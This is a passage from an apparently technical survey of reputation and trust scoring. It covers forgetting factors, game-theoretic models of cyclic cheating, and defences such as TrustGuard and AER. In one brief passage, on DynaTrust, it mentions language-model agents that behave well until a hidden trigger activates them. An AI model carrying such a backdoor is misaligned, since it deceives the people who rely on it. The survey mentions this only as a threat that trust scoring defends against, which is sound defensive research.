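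That is no longer true when item values vary. In simulations of 100 sales with values spread evenly over a range, cheating was lowest with factors between 0.59 and 0.65, which give an effective memory of two to three ratings. Fan and colleagues warn that a smaller factor may encourage cyclic cheating, because the seller can rebuild its score quickly. When they included occasional very expensive items, cheating increased rapidly as values became more uneven, even with the best factor.

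Designers of real markets shouldn't copy those low factors directly. The simulated buyers always rated correctly, so the results don't show how much a short memory hurts honest sellers.

### When a longer record adds nothing

Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, drops the assumption of a fixed response. In his model, buyers know that the seller is opportunistic, know its costs, and pay what they correctly expect the item to be worth. They see how many of the seller's N stored ratings are bad. Each new rating replaces one of the N at random, so the seller can't time its cheating for when a bad rating drops out.

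In the best equilibrium, the seller is always honest while it has no bad ratings, and becomes more likely to cheat as they accumulate. Buyers expect this and pay less to a seller with more bad ratings, which gives the seller a reason to avoid the first one. Dellarocas proves that if the profit margin is high enough, the seller's highest possible income doesn't depend on N, so it is the same whether the record contains one rating, a hundred, or the full history.

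Suppose honest service costs the seller $10 more per sale than cheating. Honest sellers get a bad rating by accident 5% of the time, and cheats get one 95% of the time. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a bad rating by 90 percentage points, so a bad rating must cost the seller about $11.11 in future income to cancel out the $10 saved by cheating. A longer record spreads that loss over more sales but doesn't change its total. Accidental bad ratings therefore cost an honest seller 5% of that amount, or about $0.56 a sale, however long the record is. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), the published version of this work, likewise traces the lost efficiency to "unfair" bad ratings.

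The required profit margin does depend on N. At a patience of 0.9 and with the same error rates, buyers must value good service at 1.37 times the cost of providing it if the record holds one rating, and at 2.61 times if it holds ten. At a patience of 0.99 the figures are 1.25 and 1.36, so a short record again matters more when the seller is impatient.

The case for a window of one rating is stronger when agents can easily get new names. To make re-entering under a new name pointless, the system has to start every newcomer with the worst possible record, which is N bad ratings. At a patience of 0.9, an honest newcomer then loses about $12 of future income if N is 1 and about $123 if N is 10.

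*TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) objects that the result assumes error-free feedback and rational agents, and argues that a longer history steadies the score when feedback contains accidental or dishonest errors. The objection is only partly right, because the 2003 paper does allow for random mistakes by buyers. In its model, these mistakes make the market less efficient and raise the required margin, but a longer record still doesn't help. However, the proof doesn't cover coordinated false ratings or sellers that aren't rational in the way the model assumes.

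A more basic limit is also that every seller in this model is opportunistic and every buyer knows it, so ratings serve only to sanction sellers. A single rating would be of little use for signalling.

Srivatsa and colleagues tested history lengths against attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods. They measured the burden on the attackers as the average amount by which their conduct exceeded their trust score. With histories of 5, 10 and 15 periods, the burdens were in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02. But at least two of these runs also gave current and past behaviour different weights, so the length of the history may not explain the whole difference. The attackers also kept to a fixed rhythm, and Srivatsa and colleagues note that an attacker that knew the length of the history would match its rhythm to that length.

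### A procedure for unknown patience

Designers can rarely observe patience, but they can put a lower limit on it and choose a window from there.

1. Estimate b(s) from how prices and sales change when a seller's score falls.
2. Estimate q by comparing the value of a typical sale with the most a seller could gain from one lie.
3. Choose the lowest patience worth planning for, using the rate at which sellers leave. If one in ten leaves between one sale and the next, that is at most 0.9.
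4. Calculate F for each window at this patience and at a much higher one, and pick a window that does well at both. For any given window, F rises with patience, so if honesty pays for the least patient seller, it also pays for the others.
5. Check how often accidental bad ratings would take an honest seller below the trust threshold.

When in doubt, a window that is too short is safer than one that is too long. In the example with b(s) = s², choosing three when ten would be best lowers F from 1.80 to 1.63, while choosing ten when three would be best lowers it from 1.355 to 1.11. A window of five gives at least 97% of the highest F at both levels of patience. With a threshold of 0.8, it would shut out an honest seller about 8% of the time if the seller loses one parcel in ten. If that is too often, the designer has to lengthen the window or lower the threshold, either of which allows more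 cheating.

The window that best predicts buyers' choices may not be the one that makes honesty pay. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for a marketplace of AI agents, used past dealings to predict which provider each of 813 buyers would choose next. Its first guess was right 12.9% of the time with 15 days of history, 24.7% with 30 days and 21.2% with 45. These results support using 30 days to predict buyers' choices, but they don't show whether a provider would gain by cheating.

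The procedure fails for an agent that is about to leave. Even if a single bad rating ended a seller's business, the seller would lose at most δ/(1 − δ) times what it could gain from the most profitable lie. When patience δ is below 0.5, that loss is smaller than the gain, so no window can make every lie unprofitable. With b(s) = s², this happens below a patience of about 0.76. In an agent's last sale δ is 0, and so is F for every T. Gatta and colleagues include patience among the factors that decide whether an agent preserves its reputation or exploits it. Buyers can't tell from the ratings which agents are about to leave, so they need a limit on how much any one agent can take.

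## Permanent and limited records in game theory

The calculation of the best window treated buyers' response to a score as fixed. Most game theorists assume instead that buyers know some sellers are opportunistic, work out what such a seller would do with a given record, and order accordingly. The seller anticipates this. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, and buyers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In these models, a seller's reputation is the probability buyers assign to the claim that it is committed to honesty, which is different from its score.

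### Why imitating a committed seller pays

Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, developed game-theoretic models of reputation in 1982. A standard example is a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than tolerating it, so it won't fight in the last town. Everyone foresees this, so the chain gains nothing by fighting in the second-to-last town either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. But if there is a small chance that the chain is the type that always fights, an ordinary chain has reason to fight early on so that competitors take it for that type.

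Fudenberg and Levine turned this into a general guarantee in 1989. A game from Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, shows how it works. Read as a market, it has these payoffs:

| | Buyer orders a lot | Buyer orders a little |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | seller 2, buyer 3 | seller 0, buyer 2 |
| Seller cheats | seller 3, buyer 0 | seller 1, buyer 1 |

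Cheating always earns the seller 1 more on the current sale. A large order is better for the buyer only if the chance that the seller will be honest is above one half. As in Dellarocas's auction, a seller known to be opportunistic therefore earns only 1 in a single sale.

Now suppose that buyers see every past sale, ratings are always correct, and 1% of sellers are committed. If buyers believe that the seller is committed with probability p, and that an opportunistic seller would be honest this time with probability h, then one honest sale raises their belief to

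p / (p + (1 − p)h).

If a buyer starts with a belief of p = 0.01 that the seller is committed to honesty, and expects an uncommitted seller to be honest with probability h = 0.4, one honest sale raises that belief to about 0.025. With h at 0, the belief rises to 1, because only a committed seller would have been honest. With h at 1, it stays at 0.01, but the buyer already expected honesty from both types and so ordered a lot.

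The denominator is the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller will be honest. A buyer places a small order only when that estimate is one half or less, so each honest sale on a small order at least doubles the belief that the seller is committed to honesty. Six doublings raise that belief from 1% to 64%, and from then on every buyer places a large order. A seller that is always honest therefore gets at most six small orders in its career, or at most nine if only one seller in a thousand is committed.

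With a patience of 0.99, those six sales cost the seller little. Its discounted average income is at least 2 × 0.99^6, or 1.88 a sale, compared with 1 if buyers knew its type. At a patience of 0.9, the guarantee falls to 1.06. The guarantee holds in every equilibrium because the argument doesn't depend on the value of h. But it is only a minimum. An opportunistic seller might earn even more by cheating at some point, so the guarantee doesn't imply that the seller stays honest.

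Fudenberg and Levine extended the guarantee to noisy ratings in 1992. Suppose an honest sale gets a good rating 90% of the time and a cheat gets one 10% of the time. If buyers know that a patient seller is opportunistic, the seller can earn at most 1.875 a sale in this game, according to a formula in Cripps and colleagues. If buyers see even a small chance that the seller is committed to honesty, a sufficiently patient seller is guaranteed almost 2 a sale.

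### Why a complete record wears out

The extra income doesn't last. Cripps and colleagues study buyers who see every rating since the seller started, and every earlier buyer's order. A seller can get a good or bad rating whether or not it cheats, but with enough ratings buyers could tell how often it cheats. In every equilibrium, the probability buyers assign to an opportunistic seller being committed eventually falls to zero.

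The proof supposes the opposite and arrives at a contradiction:

1. Buyers' belief must settle down. Bayes' rule gives them no reason to expect it to rise or fall on average, and it can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so it converges.
2. Suppose it settles above zero although the seller is opportunistic. Ratings have then stopped moving the belief, which is possible only if buyers expect both types to behave alike. Otherwise each rating would still be evidence.
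3. Buyers who expect honesty from both types order a lot. The seller sees every rating that they see, so it can work out that they will almost certainly keep doing so, whatever the next rating is.
4. Cheating now earns the seller 1 more and costs it almost nothing later, so it cheats.
5. Buyers in step 2 expected it to be honest. In an equilibrium they can't go on being wrong about this, so the belief can't have settled above zero.

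The decline can be very slow. Suppose opportunistic sellers cheat in 2% of sales and buyers know this rate. With the error rates above, a committed seller gets bad ratings in 10% of its sales and an opportunistic one in 11.6%. One bad rating lowers a buyer's belief that the seller is committed from 50% to only 46%, and it takes roughly 3,400 ratings of an opportunistic seller to bring that belief down to 1%. The full-history averages would settle at 0.90 and 0.884, a difference few real buyers would notice.

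This result depends on noise in the ratings. If ratings were always correct, cheating once would reveal the seller's type, and buyers could order little from it from then on. That threat can keep an opportunistic seller honest permanently. With noise, cheating looks much like bad luck, so no single instance brings a heavy penalty, and the seller cheats often enough that buyers eventually learn its type. A follow-up paper, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), extends the result to sellers who can't observe what their customers believe.

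The two theorems are compatible, even though one guarantees a patient seller a committed seller's income and the other implies that it will certainly lose its reputation. Fudenberg and Levine fix buyers' initial belief that the seller is committed and ask how patient the seller must be to get that income, while Cripps and colleagues fix the seller's patience and follow it through its career. As buyers' belief weakens, the guarantee requires more patience, until it requires more than the seller has. By then the seller has earned most of its discounted income, but later buyers do worse than earlier ones.

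A seller that has lost its reputation may still be honest in some sales. Play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everybody knows the seller is opportunistic, and that game may have many equilibria. In one, with a patience of 0.9, buyers react only to the latest rating. They always order a lot after a good rating and do so 31% of the time after a bad one, and the seller is honest in half its sales. But Cripps and colleagues also show that, under a technical condition, there are equilibria in which the seller almost certainly ends up cheating in every sale.

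### New owners and replaceable agents

Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing buyers' uncertainty about the seller. A change of type could do this. Suppose that before each sale there is a 1% chance that an account has a new owner, and that one new owner in ten is committed. Even after proof of cheating, buyers then believe there is a 0.1% chance that the next sale comes from a committed seller. In the game above, nine honest sales on small orders would be enough to win back large ones. The seller still can't relax afterwards, because buyers know that the account may have changed hands again and keep learning from new ratings.

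Competition and short memory can also sustain a reputation, according to Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) in *Replacement and Reputation*. They study another way, which is to let buyers drop an agent and try a new one. Their agents are politicians, though the model also fits managers or service providers. Voters see an incumbent's past performance, which reflects effort imperfectly, and either keep the incumbent or draw a new politician from a large pool. Some politicians always work hard, while the rest do so only to stay in office.

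If working is easy enough, performance reveals enough about effort and politicians are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But there are also equilibria in which some of them shirk forever. Voters in these equilibria sometimes replace an incumbent with a better-than-average record, because they expect an opportunist with that record to shirk more than a newcomer would. Surprisingly, if incentives are too weak for opportunists to work all the time, every equilibrium eventually leads to a politician who always works staying in office permanently. Opportunists shirk, and voters infer this from their records and replace them, until a politician who always works builds a good enough record to stay.

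Learning that a seller is opportunistic is useful to buyers who can leave, but bad news for buyers who are stuck with that seller. The result assumes that the pool always contains the same share of good sellers and that replaced sellers never come back. An online market with free accounts satisfies neither condition very well, since dropped sellers can rejoin the pool as newcomers.

### Cleaning a record in order to exploit it

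*Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) models a firm whose full record exists, but customers must pay to see it, and looking further back costs more. An opportunistic firm behaves well until even the customers who look back furthest can't see its last offence. It then exploits the customers who, as Liu puts it, trust it most, and starts again. An earlier version of the paper shows that this cycle appears in every equilibrium, for many games and cost structures. It also derives, rather than assumes, that customers choose at random how much of the record to buy. If nobody looked, the firm would always cheat and looking would be worth the money, but if everybody looked at the whole record, there would be little cheating to find.

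Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, limit the record itself. Each buyer sees what the seller did in the last few dealings, in sequence, but not how much earlier buyers bought. Every equilibrium is again cyclical. While the seller is repairing its record, buyers can see a recent cheat and so know for certain that the seller is opportunistic, yet they trust it more with each honest sale.

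They do so because they can see what the seller is working towards. In a simplified version with camera sellers, honesty earns a quarter of an order's value, cheating earns all of it, buyers see the seller's last three dealings, and the seller's patience is 0.9. With a clean record, the seller gets a $400 order, keeps the money and ships nothing. It then needs three honest sales to get another $400 order. Working backwards from that order gives the largest orders the seller will honour in the meantime, which are about $129 straight after the cheat, $236 after one honest sale and $325 after two. It would cheat on anything larger and then need three honest sales again.

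Each of those three buyers knows the seller is an opportunist but deals safely by keeping the order too small to be worth cheating on. As the chance to cheat the fourth buyer gets closer, the seller will pass up larger gains to reach it, so orders grow. The fourth buyer sees three honest dealings, can't distinguish this seller from a committed one, and loses $400. That buyer's order is still reasonable if enough sellers with clean records are committed. The seller earns about $573 over the four sales, compared with $400 if it had filled four orders of $400 honestly. Liu and Skrzypacz call the rising trust a reputation bubble, which informed buyers profit from and help to grow at the expense of uninformed buyers who come later.

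The con-man theorems describe a similar cycle but don't model how buyers respond. In this model, the cycle continues even though buyers understand it perfectly. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller that lies steadily does at least as well as one that alternates. They attribute the difference between the two models to the buyers' problem of inferring a seller's type from a short record. Their seller can also switch between honesty and lying at no cost, and it gains in proportion to how often it lies.

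The effect of limiting records also depends on whether buyers can see what earlier buyers did. Sperisen (2015), in *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games*, examines a market for car repairs in which motorists fear a bad mechanic who always replaces the engine. With a full history, a good but patient mechanic would perform needless tune-ups to prove that he isn't the bad one. Motorists foresee this, so nobody hires him. Shortening the history doesn't prevent this failure if motorists still see a long enough stretch of recent repairs and hiring decisions. Motorists who saw the early repairs acted on them, and later motorists draw conclusions from those actions, so the old information still affects hiring after the repairs themselves have dropped out of view.

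A mechanic whom nobody hires can't repair his record, whereas the seller in Liu and Skrzypacz's model can always add an honest transaction. Their theorem therefore suits markets where a distrusted seller still gets small orders, and fits less well where buyers refuse to deal with anyone below a threshold.

Sperisen also models word of mouth that fades. A customer sees the latest dealing with probability λ, the one before with probability λ², and so on. If λ is low enough, the seller ignores its reputation and does whatever is most profitable on the current sale. This still happens with a patient mechanic when λ is one third, which means that an average of 0.5 later customers see each customer's experience. The result extends to any such game in which one action, such as cheating in the camera market, always gives the long-lived player the highest payoff in a single dealing.

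### Why a short count can beat a long one

On some sites, buyers see how many good and bad ratings a seller received recently but not their order. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studies buyers who know only how many times the seller was honest in its last K sales, and who don't know how long it has been trading. The seller makes customized goods and can either follow a buyer's specifications, which is costly, or ship a standard product. The buyer can keep the whole order or return part of it.

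In every equilibrium, a patient seller can secure almost a committed seller's income by always being honest, even if the record covers only the latest sale. The proof relies on what Pei calls the no-back-loop property, which means that a seller never gains by cheating with a clean record and later cleaning it again. Compare a seller whose record is clean with one whose only cheat is about to drop out of the record of the last K sales. Either seller will have a clean record after an honest sale, and a record with one cheat, in the latest sale, after cheating. The same action therefore gives both sellers the same future, so only today's payoff can make them act differently.

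The argument assumes that cheating on specifications saves the seller less when the buyer trusts it. This is because a distrustful buyer returns goods, and customized returns are hard to resell. If buyers trust a clean record more, a seller with one has less reason to cheat than a seller still repairing its record. If they don't, the seller had no reason to repair its record. Either way, the cycle of repairing the record and then exploiting it breaks down.

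Buyers can't tell from that floor on the seller's income how often they will be cheated. Pei finds the memory length, counted in sales, at which regular cheating becomes possible. If buyers keep the whole order only when the chance of honesty is at least x, this cutoff is 1/(1 − x), rounded up, so it is five when x = 0.8. In that case, with a memory of one to four sales, a patient seller is honest almost all the time in every equilibrium. With a memory of five or more, there are also equilibria in which the seller cheats regularly, and as the memory grows, the share of cheats in the worst of these approaches 20%.

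A longer memory lets more buyers see each cheat but makes each of them less willing to punish it. Suppose buyers think that an opportunistic seller cheats once every ten sales, and they see the number of cheats in the last ten. One cheat proves that the seller is opportunistic, but a buyer doesn't know where the seller is in the cycle. The buyer therefore estimates only about a 10% risk of being cheated next, accepts it, and keeps the order, so the seller loses nothing by cheating once every ten sales. If buyers instead see the last four sales and expect one cheat every four, the risk is 25%. That is too high for them to accept, so they punish the seller for a cheat, and the seller prefers never to cheat.

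Pei's conclusion about short memories is thus nearly the opposite of Liu and Skrzypacz's. Pei attributes this to two differences between the models: whether buyers see the order of past dealings, and whether trust makes cheating more or less tempting. A seller who takes payment in advance and ships nothing steals more when the order is bigger, so the reputation bubble seems the better model of the camera market. The short count fits cases where dishonesty means skimping on effort and customers' trust makes that effort worthwhile.

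Both models need a committed type. Pei (2018) replaces it with sellers who are all tempted to betray buyers, each to a different degree that only that seller knows. In the equilibria most profitable for the seller, it builds its reputation and uses it up gradually.

### Ratings that a central rater designs

A platform can see all of a seller's past ratings but show buyers only a summary. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, considers buyers who see only an announcement, such as a number of stars, that the platform makes each period by a fixed rule. Hiding the ratings in this way can improve on what full disclosure could achieve if there is some initial chance that the seller is committed, but not if everyone knows that the seller is opportunistic. When there is such a chance, some system with a finite number of announcements has an equilibrium in which the seller's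 expected income stays close to a committed seller's at every point in its career.

This model also has noisy ratings, so it shows a way to avoid the result of Cripps and colleagues. Buyers see only stars, so they never collect the thousands of ratings that would reveal the seller's type, and the seller can still lose a star for a bad rating late in its career. This works only if the platform follows its announced rule and buyers have no other source of information. Ekmekci proves only that a good equilibrium exists, so the same rating system might also have a worse one.

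Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, ask which rating gets the most effort out of a worker. Their model has no committed type; instead, the worker's ability is uncertain and changes over time. Employers see only the rating and pay what they expect the worker to produce. The worker has a reason to make an effort because good results suggest high ability.

The best rating is the sum of two exponentially fading totals of past results, and no single forgetting factor can reproduce its weights. According to an earlier version of Hörner and Lambert's paper, one total reflects the rater's belief about the worker and the other reflects the worker's preferences. Good work can even lower some later ratings. For example, a score might add a total that fades by a factor of 0.7 with each result and subtract 30% of one that fades by 0.95. A good result would then raise the score by 0.70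 at first but lower it by 0.06 after five more results.

These weights come from a model in which workers differ in ability and choose how hard to work. They give us reason to doubt that a single forgetting factor is ideal, but a designer worried about sellers who build trust in order to steal shouldn't copy them.

### Erased, cleared and hidden records

All these results assume that the seller can't tamper with the record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a seller can pay to erase bad reviews, for example by persuading customers to withdraw them, and buyers can't see how many it has erased. The absence of bad reviews is then weak evidence, so buyers rely on the number of good ones, and their trust grows with that number in every equilibrium. In the models of Liu and of Liu and Skrzypacz, by contrast, only the time since the latest bad review matters. When sellers can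 erase bad reviews, a patient seller can lose all the benefit of building a reputation if it stays in the market long enough.

A platform that clears records can do similar harm. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) models agents who deal with others once when young and once when old, with a single mark as the only link between the two dealings. That mark can be enough to make strategic agents behave well when young. Their incentive weakens the more often the system clears the mark, and if the system always clears it, they always defect. When the temptation to defect is strong, mostly good and mostly bad behaviour can both be stable under the same rules, with a tipping point between them.

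*Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) models buyers who each see only a limited part of a seller's past conduct and learn mainly from what earlier buyers chose. They can learn so slowly that a good reputation is worth nothing to the seller, however patient the seller is. The model is intended for local retail in developing countries, where formal records are scarce. Showing buyers the complete record would be one remedy, the opposite of Pei's advice for customized goods.

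### Noise, record length and changing types

The main results differ in whether ratings contain errors, how much of the past buyers see, and whether an agent's type can change.

| Result | Ratings | What buyers see | Agent's type | Outcome for opportunistic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Levine | Correct or noisy | Everything | Fixed | A patient one can earn nearly a committed seller's income |
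| Cripps and colleagues | Noisy | Everything | Fixed | Buyers eventually identify it |
| Kartik and colleagues | Noisy | The current agent's whole record | Fixed, but agents are replaceable | If incentives are weak, voters eventually replace every one |
| Liu | Correct | As much as they pay for | Fixed | It cheats in cycles |
| Liu and Skrzypacz | Correct | The last few dealings, in order | Fixed | It cheats in cycles |
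| Pei | Correct | A count over the last K dealings | Fixed | Almost always honest if K is below the cutoff |
| Ekmekci | Noisy | The platform's announcement | Fixed | Its reputation can last |
| Hörner and Lambert | Noisy | A weighted summary | Ability changes | No opportunistic type; two running totals draw out the most effort |

When the record is complete and types are fixed, whether a reputation can be permanent depends on noise. That problem disappears when types change, because old evidence never establishes what the agent is like now. When buyers see only recent conduct, the outcome depends on details that a designer partly controls, such as whether the page shows dates or only totals.

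The table also has no theorem for many real markets, in which buyers see a plain window of recent ratings, parcels sometimes go missing, and accounts sometimes change hands. The theorems on short windows assume correct records, while those on noisy ratings assume that buyers see either the full record or a summary designed for the purpose. A designer of such a market has to use simulation or the fixed-response calculations, which model buyers more crudely.

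## Scores that fall faster than they rise

In most of the scores described so far, a good rating and a bad one of the same age count equally. Many current defences instead lower the score more for a bad rating than they raise it for a good one. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of simulated environments for training agents that both cooperate and compete, lowers trust three times as fast as it raises it. In its example, one defection erases 25 steps of accumulated trust within five steps. The ratio is within the range found in research on human trust, in studies of marriages, repeated games and product failures.

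*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* calls a trust model resistant to cyclic cheating if a run of bad dealings lowers the score more than an equally long run of good ones raises it. This is a weak test, because Yu and Singh's model passes it with α at 0.05 and β at −0.5, even though a con-man can keep cheating indefinitely by dealing honestly 14 times for every cheat. A better test would consider how much larger the drop is than the rise, and whether that difference grows as the agent keeps cheating.

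### Counting bad ratings more heavily

The simplest method is to multiply each bad rating by a penalty, w. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, do this with a beta score for language-model agents that may behave well until a hidden trigger sets them off. Without the imaginary ratings, the score is

trust = G / (G + wB),

where G and B are the totals of good and bad ratings. The recovery cost becomes wT / (1 − T). With a penalty of five and a threshold of 0.8, a con-man needs 20 honest dealings per cheat instead of four.

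A plain average with a threshold of 20/21, or 0.952, would have the same effect. Both rules require 20 good ratings for every bad one, so they accept and reject the same sellers. This remains true if good and bad ratings fade at the same rate. A heavier penalty is therefore equivalent to a higher threshold and shuts out the same honest sellers. For example, the camera seller that loses one parcel in ten would settle at a score of 0.64 under the heavier penalty.

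If bad ratings fade more slowly than good ones, a seller's score takes longer to recover from cheating but still drops as quickly when the seller cheats. Suppose good ratings in a beta score fade by a factor of 0.9 and bad ones by 0.98. A seller with a long clean record falls below 0.8 after two cheats, as it would if both faded by 0.9, but it then needs 11 honest sales instead of three to get back to 0.8.

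*Secure IoT Routing* (2022) tested this idea on networks of small devices that pass on one another's messages, where attackers drop some of them. Of the schemes with unequal forgetting speeds, 79% did better than the best scheme with equal speeds. According to the paper, too large a difference between the speeds makes a scheme oversensitive to bad behaviour and may raise more false alarms. In the camera market, factors of 0.9 and 0.98 would keep the score of the seller that loses one parcel in ten at around 0.63, which would put that seller out of business.

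### TrustGuard

Srivatsa and colleagues borrowed the design of TrustGuard from the controllers that engineers use to keep a machine steady. TrustGuard divides time into periods and calculates three numbers for each agent. R is the average of the current period's ratings, H is an average over earlier periods, and D is the change, R − H. The score is

trust = αR + βH + γD,

where γ takes a small value, γ1, if conduct has improved and a larger one, γ2, if it has got worse. (α and β are simply weights here, unrelated to those in Yu and Singh's model.)

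In one simulation, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, γ1 was 0.05 and γ2 was 0.2. Suppose an agent with a clean record cheats in every dealing of the current period. Then R is 0, H is 1 and D is −1, so the score is 0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 without the last term.

If H is a plain average of the last five periods and the agent keeps cheating, its score falls further, to 0.48, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.12. If it then turns honest, the score rises to 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. One bad period took the score below a threshold of 0.8, and after five bad periods the agent needs five good ones to get back above it.

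Because D is the difference between R and H, the formula is a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on whether conduct is getting better or worse. When conduct gets worse, the current period counts for 40% and the history for 60%. When it improves, they count for 25% and 75%. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend making γ2 larger than β, but didn't do so in this simulation. If they had, the history would have had a negative weight whenever conduct got worse, so a better past would have lowered the agent's score.

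TrustGuard can also compute a pessimistic average, which weights each past period by the inverse of its score (1/R) so that the worst periods count most. If nine periods score 1 and one scores 0.1, the plain average is 0.91 and the pessimistic average is 0.53. In the simulations, this weighting made a high score harder to reach and easier to lose. An exponentially fading average, by contrast, rose so steeply after a bad spell that Srivatsa and colleagues considered it unsuitable.

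### How much TrustGuard costs an attacker

Srivatsa and colleagues found that, with TrustGuard's adjustments, an attacker's loss, measured as the gap between its average conduct and its average score, rose in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02 for histories of 5, 10 and 15 periods. Under a model without those adjustments, the loss was close to zero for every history length.

That near-zero result follows from the measure. Over a long run, a plain average overrates an agent in its bad phases by as much as it underrates it in its good ones. If TrustGuard's history is also a plain average, the cost comes entirely from the gap between γ1 and γ2. With the settings above, that cost is about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, a ratio of 0.55 : 1 : 1.09. The reported 3.02 therefore probably comes from something other than the length of the history, perhaps a pessimistic average.

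Srivatsa and colleagues also compared other attackers with those that switched suddenly at regular intervals. Attackers that switched at random intervals paid 2.28 times as much, those that moved between random levels of honesty paid 2.08 times as much, and those that changed gradually paid 1.36 times as much.

A con-man doesn't have to time its cheating to the length of the history, because shorter bad spells can work well too. With a plain history of five periods, an agent that cheats throughout one period in five scores 0.85 in each of the other four. If the threshold is 0.8, it loses buyers' trust for only one period at a time. It can then cheat for the same share of the time as a full-history average allows, if it can find someone to deal with while its score is low.

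A longer history makes it harder to wait out a long bad spell, but storing every period takes space. TrustGuard's answer is a compressed memory, which keeps less detail about older periods. The first number covers the latest period, the second the two before it, the third the four before those, and so on. Eight numbers cover about 256 periods. After each period, TrustGuard updates the number in position j, counting from 0, by

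new value = [(2^j − 1) × old value + old value in position j − 1] / 2^j.

In a simulation where attackers switched between good and bad behavior every 100 periods, a model that kept only the last ten periods lost all record of 100 bad periods after ten good ones. The compressed memory still retained some of that evidence. According to Srivatsa and colleagues, however, an agent can erase its past by behaving well for 256 periods. Strictly, the oldest evidence fades rather than vanishes, since the last number in the memory keeps 127/128 of its value at each update, but a patient agent can still restore its score through sustained good behavior.

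### AER

Salehi-Abari and White designed AER to stop the con-man from repeating its trick at the same price. It starts from Yu and Singh's model, in which α sets how much an honest dealing raises the score and β, a negative number, sets how much a cheat lowers it. In AER these numbers change with every cheat:

new α = α × (1 − |β|)

new β = β − d × (1 + β),

where d is a discount between 0 and 1. The first rule slows later gains, and the second enlarges later losses. AER applies both before it lowers the score, so even the first cheat costs more than it would have in the original model.

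If α is 0.1, β is −0.3 and the discount is 0.1, the first cheat lowers α to 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07, and β to −0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7, or −0.37. Recovery then takes ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α) honest dealings, as in Yu and Singh's model, which is ln 0.63 / ln 0.93, or 6.4. The table continues the calculation.

| Cheat | α afterwards | β afterwards | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.070 | −0.37 | 6.4 |
| 2nd | 0.044 | −0.43 | 12.6 |
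| 3rd | 0.025 | −0.49 | 26.6 |
| 4th | 0.013 | −0.54 | 61 |
| 5th | 0.006 | −0.59 | 150 |
| 6th | 0.002 | −0.63 | 408 |
| 7th | 0.001 | −0.67 | 1,214 |

Without AER, a con-man with the same starting values needs 3.4 honest dealings to recover from each cheat. If it had just reached the threshold, it could cheat about 230 times in its next 1,000 dealings, compared with seven times under AER. Salehi-Abari and White prove that under AER each cheat takes more honest dealings to repair than the one before. The number grows faster than the exponential rate they describe, because it is multiplied by a larger factor each time.

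The original 2009 version differed in two ways. Its discount grew as the score moved away from zero in either direction, so cheating by a highly trusted agent did more lasting damage. α also recovered towards its starting value as the agent dealt honestly, although β never did. The proofs cover only the simpler version, in which neither α nor β recovers.

### Honest agents that make mistakes

AER does not distinguish cheating from accidents. Suppose an honest seller ships cameras, and every fiftieth one breaks on the way. At first, the seller needs only 6.4 good sales to restore its score after an accident, and it makes 49 before the next one. After the fourth accident it needs 61, so its score can't fully recover before the fifth.

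By then the seller has a nearly perfect score, which protects it for a while. The threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.6 on AER's scale from −1 to 1. The seller falls below that at its twelfth accident, after about 600 sales. It would then need more than 100,000 sales without an accident to get back to the threshold.

Under AER, any agent with a constant error rate above zero will end up distrusted if it stays in business long enough, and a lower error rate only delays this. The number of dealings needed to recover from an accident grows without limit, so it will eventually exceed the number of dealings between accidents.

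TrustGuard penalizes the same seller much less. If each sale is its own period and the history is a plain average of the last five, an accident lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. One good sale then raises it to 0.85, and five more return it to 1. The score averages 0.98 and is below 0.8 about 2% of the time, mostly right after an accident.

The next table compares the rules for two honest sellers, assuming that buyers keep dealing with a seller whose score is low and, for AER, that the accidents are evenly spaced.

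| Rule, with a threshold of 0.8 | 2% bad outcomes | 10% bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, bad ratings count five times | Settles at 0.91 | Settles at 0.64 |
| TrustGuard, plain history of five sales | Below threshold 2% of the time | Below threshold 17% of the time |
| TrustGuard, pessimistic history of five sales | Below threshold 11% of the time | Below threshold 47% of the time |
| AER | Shut out after about 600 sales | Shut out after about 30 sales |

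The pessimistic history does badly here because a period whose only sale failed has an R of 0, so weighting by 1/R makes that period outweigh all the others. With 50 sales in each period, R would rarely fall far below 0.98 for the more reliable seller, and the two kinds of history would give almost the same score. Longer periods protect honest sellers, but they also give a cheat more time before its score falls.

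### Does AER forgive?

Salehi-Abari and White say that AER is forgiving, though stricter after each cheat, and prove that some finite number of honest dealings will always restore the score. But recovery after a seventh accident takes 1,214 dealings. This is not forgiving in any useful sense, since most sellers would have another accident long before they got there.

Salehi-Abari and White's own 2009 simulations also count against the claim. Their con-man dealt honestly up to 40 times for each cheat, and even then the original AER ended up distrusting it. That is a failure rate of 2.4%, which is lower than that of many honest sellers. They note that the con-man could still be forgiven, but only after a very large number of honest dealings and a change in its pattern, which an honest seller with a careless courier would find harder to change.

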